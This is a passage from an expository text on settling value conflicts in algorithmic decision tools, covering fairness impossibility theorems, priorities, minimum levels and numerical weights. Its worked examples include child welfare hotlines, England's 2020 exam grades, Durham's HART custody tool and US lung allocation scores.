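Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

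- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group who get a score of 30%, the outcome occurs for 30%.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people for whom it doesn't occur also have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. To see why, let y be the average score of endangered children and x the average score of safe ones. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate:

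p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means every endangered child scores 100% and every safe child scores 0%. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judgement too.

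### When the fairness conflict goes away

Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and found a gap in error rates at every cut-off. Swapping one fairness measure for another may not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that when base rates differ, a tool can meet at most one of three requirements: flagging the same share of each group, having equal error rates, and being calibrated.

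Tolerating small differences is often more useful. If the base rates in the hotline example were 10% and 11%, the false positive rates would be 6.7% and 7.4%, and a county that allowed a gap of one percentage point would have no conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research finding that small tolerances can make several fairness measures achievable together in practice. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting all three of their conditions nearly exactly requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

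Better prediction also helps. If 90% of flags in the original example were correct instead of 50%, the false positive rates would be 0.7% and 1.7%. Group B's rate would still be more than twice group A's, but far fewer safe families would face an investigation.

Another approach is to keep the scores calibrated and equalise error rates when converting the scores into flags, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. This avoids the conflict between calibrated scores and equal error rates, but Chouldechova's formula still applies to the flags, so a flag will be correct more often in one group than in the other. In the United States, a cut-off that depended on race would probably also face a legal challenge.

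The results assume that base rates stay fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that flag reliability and error rates can both be equal across groups if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. That might happen with tax evasion, where people can decide to comply, but it is much less likely to help a child whose mother is ill. The proofs also concern outcomes that either occur or don't, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* found that they don't always carry over to outcomes such as the number of days a child spends in care.

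The base rates also come from records. If the agency counts new hotline reports as the outcome, and people report families in group B more readily, the recorded base rates can differ even when children in both groups are equally likely to be in danger. The formula would still describe the records correctly. The county should therefore check what it is measuring before it accepts the conflict as unavoidable.

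### Conflicts that more staff, data or time would remove

Suppose the hotline receives 100 calls a day and, with the low cut-off from the earlier example, flags 26 families. The county requires investigators to visit each family within 24 hours and stay at least three hours. Its ten investigators can each make two visits a day, so they can visit only 20 families. Hiring three more investigators would let the county keep both requirements and the low cut-off. A manager who overlooks this option might conclude that the county has to choose between prompt visits and thorough ones. She might also raise the cut-off, which would reduce the flags to nine but miss three more endangered children a day.

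A rule checker would miss this conflict unless the rules included the number of investigators. A team can find such conflicts by listing the staff hours, data and time each requirement uses and comparing the totals with what the agency has. It can then ask whether the requirements would still conflict if the agency had twice the resources.

Some choices between models also turn out to be practical. The earlier choice between a more accurate hotline model and a simpler one whose scores a screener could explain is an example. If the developers spent six months on the more accurate model and a week on the simpler one, the gap in accuracy may reflect that difference in effort. The county should have them work longer on the simpler model before deciding how much accuracy to give up for explainable scores.

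Missing information can cause a similar problem. The hotline's model has no data on the mother's night job, so it may treat her sleeping all day as neglect. The county could buy employment records, but that would intrude on every family's privacy. It could also have the screener ask the teacher one more question.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest a new capability for the care robot that never called an ambulance for an unconscious person. The robot could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response, to distinguish someone who refuses help from someone who can't answer. But new capabilities can create new conflicts, since a camera that detects falls also monitors people in their homes. If designers can't find a workable combination of capabilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project.

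Removing a practical conflict usually costs money. The salaries of three more investigators might otherwise pay for childcare places, so the conflict may return as a budget dispute. But it will then reach people who can change the budget, whereas a designer can only move the cut-off.

### Why a proof doesn't make the choice

When a checker or a theorem shows that requirements A and B can't both hold, at least one of them must give way, but the result doesn't show which. That depends on how bad it would be to break each, which neither the rules nor the formula specifies.

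Another pair of rules for the care robot shows how a technical repair can hide this choice. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. When someone has fallen and doesn't agree to a call, the robot must not make one for several minutes. If both happen, the rules conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but a person who falls and refuses help can then rely on that refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Letting the smoke alarm override the refusal would also remove the contradiction, while keeping the longer ban at other times. Software can confirm that either repair works, but someone has to decide how much a refusal should count.

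Some checkers can at least help people see which values are at stake. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the software found clashing rules when a patient changed her consent while a system was tracking her vital signs outdoors. The researchers could trace those rules to the values behind them, so the people deciding could discuss consent and health instead of code.

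Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about which fairness condition to drop, and Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the choice depends on how an agency uses the tool: equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A hotline score is hard to place in this scheme because an investigation is a second look for the county but can itself be a serious harm to a family.

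Townsend and colleagues hope that discussion will resolve some of these conflicts, but warn that it can also reveal deeper disagreement. They add that leaving the decision to a machine wouldn't end the argument, because people would then dispute the machine's legitimacy.

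## Settling conflicts by priorities and minimum levels

If a conflict remains after an agency has rewritten its rules, found more staff and checked its data, someone has to decide which value to compromise. Van de Poel separates disagreements between stakeholders about values from conflicts between values, which a designer could face even if she worked alone. By his definition, she faces a value conflict when she must choose between at least two designs, the best design depends on which value she judges by, and no value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if even the smallest gain in the first outweighs any loss in the second.

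If child safety took priority over every other value, for example, the designer would choose the safest tool and consider other values only to break ties. By this definition she would have no conflict to settle, but a family that the tool wrongly flagged might still see a conflict between child safety and other values.

### Why values can't simply vote

One apparently neutral solution is to rank the designs by each value and then count the results. Suppose a county is comparing three hotline tools, A, B and C.

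| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | A | B | C |
| Family unity | B | C | A |
| Transparency | C | A | B |

A ranks above B on two of the three values, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. Whichever tool the county picks, another ranks above it on two values. Awarding two points for each first place and one for each second place leaves all three tools tied at three points. If the supplier then withdraws C, A beats B by two values to one, although neither A nor B has changed.

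The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem has no general solution. His theorem is about combining people's preferences, but van de Poel applies it to design by treating each value as a voter. (A more important value can count as several voters.) With at least two values and three designs, no procedure that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It puts all the designs in order, without cycles.
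- It works however each value ranks the designs.
- If every value ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B doesn't depend on whether C is available.
- No single value dictates the overall ranking.

Engineers have long argued about whether the theorem applies to their work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design*. One reason to doubt that it does is that designers often know more than how the options rank. They may know that A finds 20 more children than B, or judge that A's weakness on family unity is worse than B's on transparency. If they can compare values in this way, they can sometimes avoid Arrow's result. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works in every case, and the county has just one case to settle.

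### Six methods

Van de Poel compares six ways of dealing with a value conflict. They differ mainly in how much they require designers to compare one value with another.

| Method | What the designer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Prices every effect and compares the totals | Money can measure every value |
| Direct trade-offs | Decides how much of one value makes up for a loss in another | The values have an exchange rate |
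| Maximin | Chooses the design whose worst score is least bad | She can compare a bad score on one value with a bad score on another |
| Satisficing | Accepts any design that reaches a minimum on every value | Each minimum has a good reason behind it |
| Judgment | Rethinks what the values mean or require | A value has more than one reasonable interpretation |
| Innovation | Looks for a new design that eases the conflict | A better design is possible |

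Only the first three methods aim to pick out the best design. The other three may leave the designer with more than one acceptable option.

Cost-benefit analysis gives a definite answer, but the prices it uses are often unreliable. People typically demand more money to give up a piece of countryside than they would pay to keep it. A county that asked parents what they would pay to avoid a needless investigation would also get lower figures from poorer parents, who have less to spend.

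Direct trade-offs compare values without converting them to money. The county could decide, for instance, that finding one more endangered child justifies up to 20 needless investigations. But some people think that gains elsewhere can't compensate for certain losses. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum arguably doesn't understand friendship. Van de Poel suggests that refusing such trade-offs may reflect a moral obligation to provide a minimum level of a value, and that trade-offs may be acceptable above that minimum.

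Maximin protects the value on which a tool scores worst, but it can lead to strange choices. If that value is safety, maximin rules out a version that is very slightly less safe but far better in every other way.

Judgment can help resolve a conflict between values, as it did when refrigerator manufacturers had to replace CFCs in the 1990s. They first took safety to mean that the coolant must not burn, so they chose HFC134a. Environmental groups opposed it because it contributed much more to global warming than flammable alternatives. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and others in Europe followed. They reinterpreted safety as a low risk of the whole refrigerator exploding, which they could achieve with a flammable coolant. Reinterpreting a value can also quietly weaken it, so the designer should check that the new version still protects people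 from what they feared.

The Dutch resolved another conflict with a new design. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open to the tides and close only when a flood threatened.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* argues that redesigning a practice may remove the need to put one value above another. That is a good reason to keep looking for better designs, but the title's claim is too strong. While base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a county can't avoid the tradeoff in Chouldechova's formula by redesigning its practices.

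Van de Poel recommends combining the methods. Designers should first reject any option that falls below a minimum set by a clear moral obligation, then try to invent better options, and finally make direct trade-offs among those that remain. If no option meets every minimum, they should ask whether to build anything at all.

### Dams, flows and designs on a par

Friedman and colleagues describe a method for handling disagreements between stakeholders, called value dams and flows. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose (a dam). There is no settled threshold, but projects have used about 7% to 10%. Designers then favour the remaining options that many people like (flows). One team showed patients mock-ups of ways to secure implanted heart devices, including a password on a bracelet and another tattooed on the skin. It then used the method to rule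 out the ones patients found objectionable.

This works best when designers have many other options. On a hotline project, the result would depend heavily on whom the county asked. If it surveyed 200 people and only ten were parents who had been through an investigation, all ten could object to a feature and still make up just 5%, too few for a dam. If it surveyed those parents separately, they might block every version of the tool. Neither objections nor popularity can prove whether a feature is right or wrong.

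Sometimes a careful comparison doesn't show that either tool is better overall. One might find more children at risk, while the other's scores are easier to explain. The two may not be equally good either, since the slightest improvement to one would then make it the better tool, and often it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par". In her view, when the usual reasons don't settle the choice, the chooser can create a new reason by making a commitment, much as promising to meet someone for lunch gives you a reason to go. An agency might commit itself to always being able to explain its decisions to parents, and choose the more explainable tool for that reason.

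The idea lets an agency admit that it made a choice instead of pretending that the evidence settled the matter. But a team short of time could call two designs on a par when it hasn't compared them properly. A commitment also can't justify a design that other reasons rule out. When the tool affects families who never agreed to it, the commitment should come from someone who answers to the public.

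### Two methods, five tools

Strict priority and minimum levels are the two methods an institution's rules are most likely to contain. To use invented figures, suppose the county has tested five tools on the same 1,000 calls, of which 100 involve a child in danger. It has also asked 20 parents to explain a score from each tool.

| Tool | Endangered children found, out of 100 | Safe families flagged, out of 900 | Parents who understood the score, out of 20 |
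|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 400 | 4 |
| Q | 88 | 180 | 6 |
| R | 82 | 150 | 17 |
| S | 80 | 90 | 12 |
| T | 65 | 45 | 14 |

Under strict priority, the county ranks its values and compares the tools on the top value alone, using the next value only to break ties. The county chooses P if child safety comes first, T if sparing safe families comes first, and R if transparency comes first.

Strict priority is simple, and outsiders can easily check whether the county followed it. It avoids Arrow's theorem by letting one value dictate the ranking. But P finds only two more children than Q and flags 220 more safe families. Strict priority gives those families no weight, so the county would have to choose P even if P flagged all 900.

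Precise measurements rarely produce exact ties, so the lower-priority values hardly ever affect the choice. The county might therefore treat a difference of up to three children as a tie, since a gap that small could be due to chance. Q would then beat P because it flags fewer safe families. But suppose a supplier offers another tool, U, which finds 86 children and flags 100 safe families. U ties with Q on safety and beats it by flagging fewer safe families. P finds four more children than U, which is too many for a tie, so P beats U. Q beats P, U beats Q, and P beats U, so the county has another cycle.

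With minimum levels, every value has to reach its minimum before the county improves any of them further. Suppose the county keeps the earlier hotline limits (at least 80 endangered children found and at most 180 safe families flagged) and also requires that at least 12 parents understand the score. P flags too many families, T finds too few children, and too few parents understand P or Q, so only R and S pass. If the county had only Q, its developers would have to make the scores easier to understand before they tried to find more than the 88 endangered children Q already finds.

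The floors don't settle the choice between R and S. R finds two more children than S but also flags 60 more safe families. The county could put safety first and choose R. That would be less risky than before because the floors limit the losses on its other values. Or it could make the trade-off directly by asking whether finding one more child justifies 30 needless investigations.

The result depends heavily on where the county sets the floors. If it allowed the tool to flag at most 90 safe families, only S would pass, and if it required the tool to find 85 children, none of the five would. Someone who already had a favourite could choose floors that only that tool would pass, so the county should set them before it sees the test results. Floors also rule out a tool that narrowly misses one of them, however well it does otherwise. A tool that found 79 children, flagged only 20 safe families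 and made sense to all 20 parents would fail. The county should be able to reconsider a floor in such a case, but only if it does so openly and gives its reasons, because a floor it could quietly waive would protect nobody.

### Birth Match

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that some child welfare tools fail because they favour certain principles of justice over the rest. Their example is Birth Match, which flags a newborn because of a parent's past child welfare record. In their reading, it serves accountability and protection from harm but neglects transparency, family rights and relationships of care.

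They point out that officials may run a mother's name through the system while she is in hospital recovering from labour. Citing earlier research, they add that the tool changes the course of two generations' lives and exposes the newborn to at least one adverse childhood experience, an early event that can damage later health.

Birth Match resembles strict priority because a past record can trigger a flag whatever the parent's life is like now. The harm it aims to prevent is rare even in high-risk cases. If preventing that harm always came first, the safest policy would still be to flag every high-risk newborn, since that would miss nobody. A limit on needless flags would rule out this policy.

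But the main fault may be failing to count the harm the agency causes, rather than giving priority to preventing harm. If contact with the system itself harms newborns, as Rodriguez and colleagues believe, then protection from harm is also a reason against most of the flags. An agency that counted this harm could put harm prevention first and still reject Birth Match. How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary visit from a nurse is a small burden worth accepting to prevent a baby's death, but unnecessarily separating a mother from her baby is a terrible harm in itself.

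Rodriguez and colleagues offer the imbalance between principles as a possible explanation but don't test it. Their advice to account for all of a system's principles is sensible, but it doesn't settle how far an agency may compromise any one of them. Minimum levels could make the advice more definite. For example, an agency might require staff to tell the parent about the flag, let her respond, and consider her present circumstances before they intervene. If staff couldn't do this quickly enough to protect a newborn, the agency should look for a different design, such as offering help to every new parent.

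### England's 2020 exam grades

England's 2020 exam grades are a national example of strict priority. After the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, the education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to maintain standards "as far as is possible" and keep the distribution of grades close to that of previous years. Ofqual also has a statutory duty to maintain standards. It described its response in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

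Teachers gave every student a grade in each subject and ranked those with the same grade. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because research suggested that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting results. The grades turned out to be generous. In A levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

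Ofqual considered three ways of adjusting schools' grades. A single national adjustment would have left differences between generous and strict schools in place. Predicting each student's grade from earlier results would have overridden the teachers' rankings on weak evidence. Ofqual therefore chose to predict the spread of grades at each school and assign those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. It tested 11 versions of this approach. Three carried a school's past results forward, five used regression to predict marks, and three used regression to predict grades.

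Ofqual tested each version of its grading model by having it predict the 2019 grades and comparing the predictions with the real ones. It required every version to reproduce the national results before it compared their accuracy for individual students. This gave the national results strict priority, since a version that failed to reproduce them couldn't be chosen, however accurate it was, and Ofqual used accuracy only to choose among the rest.

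The model Ofqual chose started from a school's past results in a subject. Suppose 20 students took biology at a school where 10% had earned an A* over the previous three years. If their earlier exam results were similar to those of past students, the top two in the ranking would get an A*, even if the teacher thought four deserved one. At a school with no recent A* grades, even an outstanding student would have little chance of getting one.

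The model put more weight on teachers' grades for small groups, where statistics were unreliable. Students in those groups therefore tended to benefit from their teachers' optimism.

According to Ofqual's summary, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. For GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, it did so in only 12 of 22 subjects. A one-grade error can lose someone a university place, so these figures were less reassuring than they sounded. The tests also ranked students by their actual 2019 marks. In 2020 the model used teachers' rankings, which contain mistakes, so it was probably less accurate.

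When the results came out in August, 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But nearly 40% were lower than the teacher's grade, as EdCentral reports, and parents, schools and students were furious. The government and Ofqual gave way, and according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of their teacher's grade and their calculated grade.

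The algorithm did fairly well on the aim that was given priority. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points, much less than it would have under the teachers' grades. But the algorithm couldn't give individual students grades they had reason to accept as their own. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later told the Covid inquiry that it didn't work, the BBC reports.

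Ofqual recognised that grading many students too low would have much more serious consequences than grading them too high. It still chose to maintain standards, with some leniency in the details, partly because these students would compete with those from other years for jobs and university places. That was a serious reason, and the priority came from a minister and a statute, so Ofqual's designers hadn't simply imposed their own preference.

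Ofqual had also consulted the public. Of those who responded, 89% supported its aims and 54% agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. Michelle Meadows, then Ofqual's deputy chief regulator, now thinks people "didn't really understand the true impact" of the proposals, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. It is easier to agree that standards matter than to agree that a particular student should lose a grade to protect those standards. Ofqual could have shown people more examples of students who would lose out.

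The head of a school trust told the Covid inquiry that, before the results came out, he had raised grave concerns with the education secretary, who replied that it was "too late to do anything" (EdCentral, *‘It’s too late to do anything’*). Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that it had been a "fundamental mistake" to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades (Camden, *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable*).

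A modest floor might not have saved the system. Ofqual could have required a person to review any result two or more grades below the teacher's. At most 3.6% of grades would have needed a review, but the rule would not have helped the far larger number of students who were marked down by one grade.

The final policy set a much stronger floor, since no student could get less than the teacher's grade. This relaxed national standards, because at least 13.9% of A-level grades had to be A*. The floor also moved much of the unfairness onto people who were less likely to notice it. Students from other years had to compete with people who had more generous grades, and students with strict teachers gained less than those with lenient ones.

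### Where rules supply a priority or a floor

The instruction to Ofqual set a priority, although "as far as is possible" left some room for judgement. The sentence Ofqual quotes from it sets no limit on how many students may get the wrong grade. A designer who had only this instruction would not know what everyone must be protected from.

New York's child welfare rules include several requirements that a designer can treat as minimum levels, because an agency can't make up for breaking one by doing especially well on another value. A foster home must be in good repair and clean enough to provide "a reasonable degree of physical comfort". Certain notices must be in plain language, in English and Spanish. A trial discharge needs the child's consent. These requirements vary in precision. It is easy to check whether a notice is in Spanish, but people will disagree about what counts as reasonable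 comfort.

The rule that courts should choose guardians of the child's religion "when practicable" is harder to classify. It is stronger than a tie-breaker, because a court should normally follow it, but weaker than a strict priority, because practical difficulties can override it. The wording doesn't settle how great those difficulties must be, so a designer would need court decisions or official guidance before building the rule into a tool that ranks possible guardians.

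Designers should look for wording that sets a condition, such as "only if" or "must", or that ranks one aim above another, such as "paramount". The order of aims in a document is weak evidence of their priority. Ofqual's first listed aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, but national standards constrained every model it tested.

The rules leave many conflicts unresolved. New York's child protection article doesn't rank its two aims, child safety and due process, so a county choosing between R and S could cite it in favour of either tool. Somebody would still have to judge whether finding two more endangered children justified investigating 60 more safe families.

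## Settling conflicts by numerical weights

The county could answer that question with a number. If it decides how many needless investigations would be as bad as one missed child, it can calculate where the cut-off should be and use the same number to compare tools.

Let p be the probability that a child is in danger, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the county investigates, it makes a mistake only when the child is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the family alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. It should investigate when leaving the family alone would cost more:

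p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

This rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of how bad the two errors are, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%, and if it is twice as bad, the cut-off is 1/3, or about 33%. A ratio also makes clear which error is worse, which the New York guideline on "type II errors" failed to do.

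The formula needs a probability. A hotline score of 17 out of 20 can't be used as one until the county has checked how often children with that score turn out to be in danger. The formula also assumes that investigations always work. If they protect only half of the endangered children, a correct flag does half as much good on average, and the cut-off under the ten-to-one ratio rises from 9% to 17%.

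An auditor can use the formula to work out a tool's error weights from its threshold. For example, if a tool flags families at a predicted risk of 20%, a miss counts as four times as bad as a false alarm.

The same ratio can rank the five invented tools that the county tested on 1,000 calls. Tool T, which flags the fewest safe families, does the least total harm if missing a child is less than 3 times as bad as a needless investigation. S is best when the ratio is between 3 and about 11, Q from there to 110, and P above 110. R met all the county's minimum levels but is never best, because the total doesn't include whether parents understand the scores.

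The county would need another weight to include that. At ten to one, R beats S only if getting one more parent in 20 to understand a score is worth more than eight needless investigations. It is hard to know how anyone would judge that, and it gets harder with every value a tool has to serve.

### Durham's custody tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, built numerical weights for different errors into a tool for its custody officers. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, forecast whether someone under arrest would, within two years, commit a serious offence (high risk), a lesser offence (moderate risk) or no offence (low risk). The tool was trained on 104,000 custody histories, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Most of its inputs concerned the suspect's offending history, and the others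 included age, gender and area.

HART was a random forest, a model that grows many decision trees from different samples of past cases and combines their forecasts. Developers can make one kind of error rarer by, for example, giving the trees more cases of the outcome they least want to miss. With three risk levels there are six possible errors, and each can have its own weight. For HART, the worst error was to rate someone low risk who then committed a serious offence. The force itself chose the relative weights, which kept that error rare but produced more forecasts that were too high.

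The police force was an awkward choice to set the ratio. The public blames the police when a suspect they released kills someone, but hardly anyone notices when they overestimate the risk from a harmless suspect, who may then lose a chance to avoid prosecution. A force that sets the ratio alone therefore has a reason to set it too cautiously, even if it acts in good faith.

HART's reported accuracy is hard to interpret. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that in a 2013 trial its low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. But only 11.2% of custody events led to a serious new offence within two years, according to the slides *Forecasting General Offending in Durham*. It would be astonishing if 88% of the people HART rated high risk went on to commit such a rare offence, especially since the model leaned towards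 caution. If the figure instead means that HART was right 88% of the time about whether a suspect would seriously reoffend, a model that never rated anyone high risk would have done just as well.

A later two-year pilot compared HART with custody sergeants. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported that HART was slightly more accurate overall. But overall accuracy counts every error equally, and the force had already decided that some errors were worse than others. A better comparison would have multiplied HART's errors and the sergeants' errors by the weights the force had given each type.

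HART profiled more than 12,000 people before Durham police stopped using it in 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. The force said that constantly refining the model to meet ethical and legal oversight took too many resources.

### From transplant law to a score

The American system for allocating donor lungs weighs many more factors, and its designers published most of their working. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 set up the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules and is overseen by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The Act calls for equitable distribution of organs and attention to children's particular needs. A federal regulation, the Final Rule, adds that allocation policies must make the best use of organs, avoid wasting them,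 avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. Where a patient lives or joins a waiting list may affect priority only as far as those aims require.

These aims conflict. The sickest patient may gain the fewest years from a transplant, and the patient who would gain most may be a thousand miles from the donor. Alcorn notes in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2020) that the governing documents call for a balance between equity and utility but don't require an even split.

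Until 2023 the network used a form of strict priority. It sorted patients into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance, and offered lungs to everyone in one class before moving to the next. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out that a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor ranked below a much healthier one 249 nautical miles away if the healthier patient had a better blood match. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* explains that this order stayed the same however much sicker the first patient became.

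In March 2023 the network replaced the classes with a Composite Allocation Score, a total of points out of 100. It calls this approach continuous distribution. Arrow's theorem does not apply because the score reflects how far patients differ on each factor, not just how they rank.

| What earns points | Aim | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to die within a year without a transplant | Reach the sickest in time | 25 | 23.61 |
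| Likely to live long in the five years after a transplant | Avoid futile transplants | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | Equal access | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | Children's needs | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | Access for earlier donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Hospital close to the donor | Efficient placement | 10 | 15 |

### How the network chose the weights

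The network's lung committee first looked at how the old rules implicitly weighted each factor. Researchers worked out which weights would roughly reproduce past match lists, a method called revealed preference analysis. Distance accounted for 81% of the result and medical priority for only 10%.

The committee then asked people directly, using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare two factors at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Suppose someone says that priority for children is twice as important as urgency, that urgency is three times as important as distance, and that priority for children is nine times as important as distance. The answers don't quite fit, since two times three is six. A common way to reconcile them is to take the geometric mean of each factor's comparisons, including a 1 for its comparison with itself:

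- **Children:** (1 × 2 × 9)^(1/3) = 2.62
- **Urgency:** (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- **Distance:** (1/9 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.33

Dividing each by their total gives weights of 64%, 28% and 8%.

In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise, spending about eight minutes each on average. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% and patients 31%. When Alcorn counted each group equally, priority for children got 22% of the weight, survival after a transplant 19%, urgency and being hard to match 18% each, earlier donors 11% and distance 10%. Only hospital staff put urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs put earlier donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last.

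The committee then tested different weights in simulations. The final round compared six sets, which gave distance a weight of 10%, 15% or 20% and gave urgency either the same weight as survival after a transplant or twice as much. All six were expected to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Researchers at MIT also calculated how much each aim would gain from a higher weight, and found that raising children's priority above 30% would not help children any further.

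The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, with 10% for distance. Its final weights resemble the public's answers, but it gave urgency and survival more weight than the public did, and gave earlier donors less than half as much. That seems reasonable, because eight minutes of comparisons from 196 volunteers can inform a decision about who gets a lung but isn't enough to justify one. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

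### Scoring two patients

Maria and Paul are two invented adults waiting for a transplant. Without one, doctors would expect Maria to live 110 days of the next year and Paul 182. With one, they would expect her to live 1,300 of the next 1,826 days and him 1,500. Maria has type O blood, which makes her harder to match, and Paul has type A. Both are compatible with the donor's blood type. Her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor and his is 40. They are the same height, have no antibodies that rule out donors and have never donated an organ, so they don't differ on the other factors.

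OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas. Under the 2023 weights, the first two are:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 25 × days / 1,826

The 2026 version replaces the 25 at the start of each formula with 23.61. It also makes the distance scale steeper. A patient's share of the distance points now falls from 85% at 400 nautical miles to 25% at 1,000.

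| | Maria, 2023 | Paul, 2023 | Maria, 2026 | Paul, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 8.83 | 4.19 | 8.34 | 3.96 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.80 | 20.54 | 16.81 | 19.39 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 9.99 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| **Total** | **39.32** | **35.02** | **36.62** | **38.40** |

The lungs go to Maria under the 2023 score and to Paul under the 2026 score, although nothing about either patient has changed. The advantage of being nearer more than triples for these two patients, from 2.3 points to 8, while official summaries describe the change as raising the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase. The network changed both the weight and the scale, and Maria would still have come first if it had changed only one of them.

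The other scales contain judgements too. The urgency curve gives about 4 points to someone who would live for half of the next year and 25 to someone who would die immediately. In 2023, being under 18 therefore counted for about as much as the difference between those two patients' scores.

### What happened after launch

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports good early results. Transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, and short-term survival after surgery did not get worse. Access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies that make matching difficult. The score replaced the old rules nationwide all at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the score.

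Patients with type O blood did less well. The network corrected the blood-type points in September 2023, six months after launch, but the gap persists. Lungs also travel further, and the organisations that recover organs increasingly skip patients on the list. HRSA calls this "allocation out of sequence", and its representative said it affected about 15% of lungs in 2024. One committee member calculated that working through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, which helps explain why staff with a perishable organ might skip some.

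HRSA found that the skipping had risen along with the new score, and the network's Board asked the lung committee for changes. On November 17, 2025, the committee reviewed simulations of three options. With a 15% weight, the typical journey would be about 100 nautical miles shorter, and the first 25 patients would be spread across 14 hospitals instead of 16, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). Deaths on the waiting list might rise slightly, though the increase was within the margin of error, and children and the shortest patients might get slightly fewer transplants.

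All twelve members who voted wanted no change until they had more data, partly because the skipping had recently declined. When asked for a fallback, nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later the Board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure. The new lung allocation scores took effect in May 2026, and HRSA (2026) then invited public comments until July 3.

A study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the change and found, according to RT Magazine, that it would push nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients down the list, with type O patients among the worst affected. Transplant programme directors in California and Washington cited the same research in their comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They wrote that West Coast hospitals already had access to about 30% fewer suitable donors than Midwest hospitals,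 and that the change more than doubled the gap between the best- and worst-placed hospitals.

The clinician Neeraj Sinha first criticised the change and then partly defended it. He argued that a greater weight on distance might give hospitals less reason to keep patients on the list until they are desperately ill. He also pointed out that the other factors keep the same proportions to one another, but this doesn't help Maria, because her advantages in urgency and blood type have shrunk compared with Paul's advantage in distance.

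### Kidneys on hold

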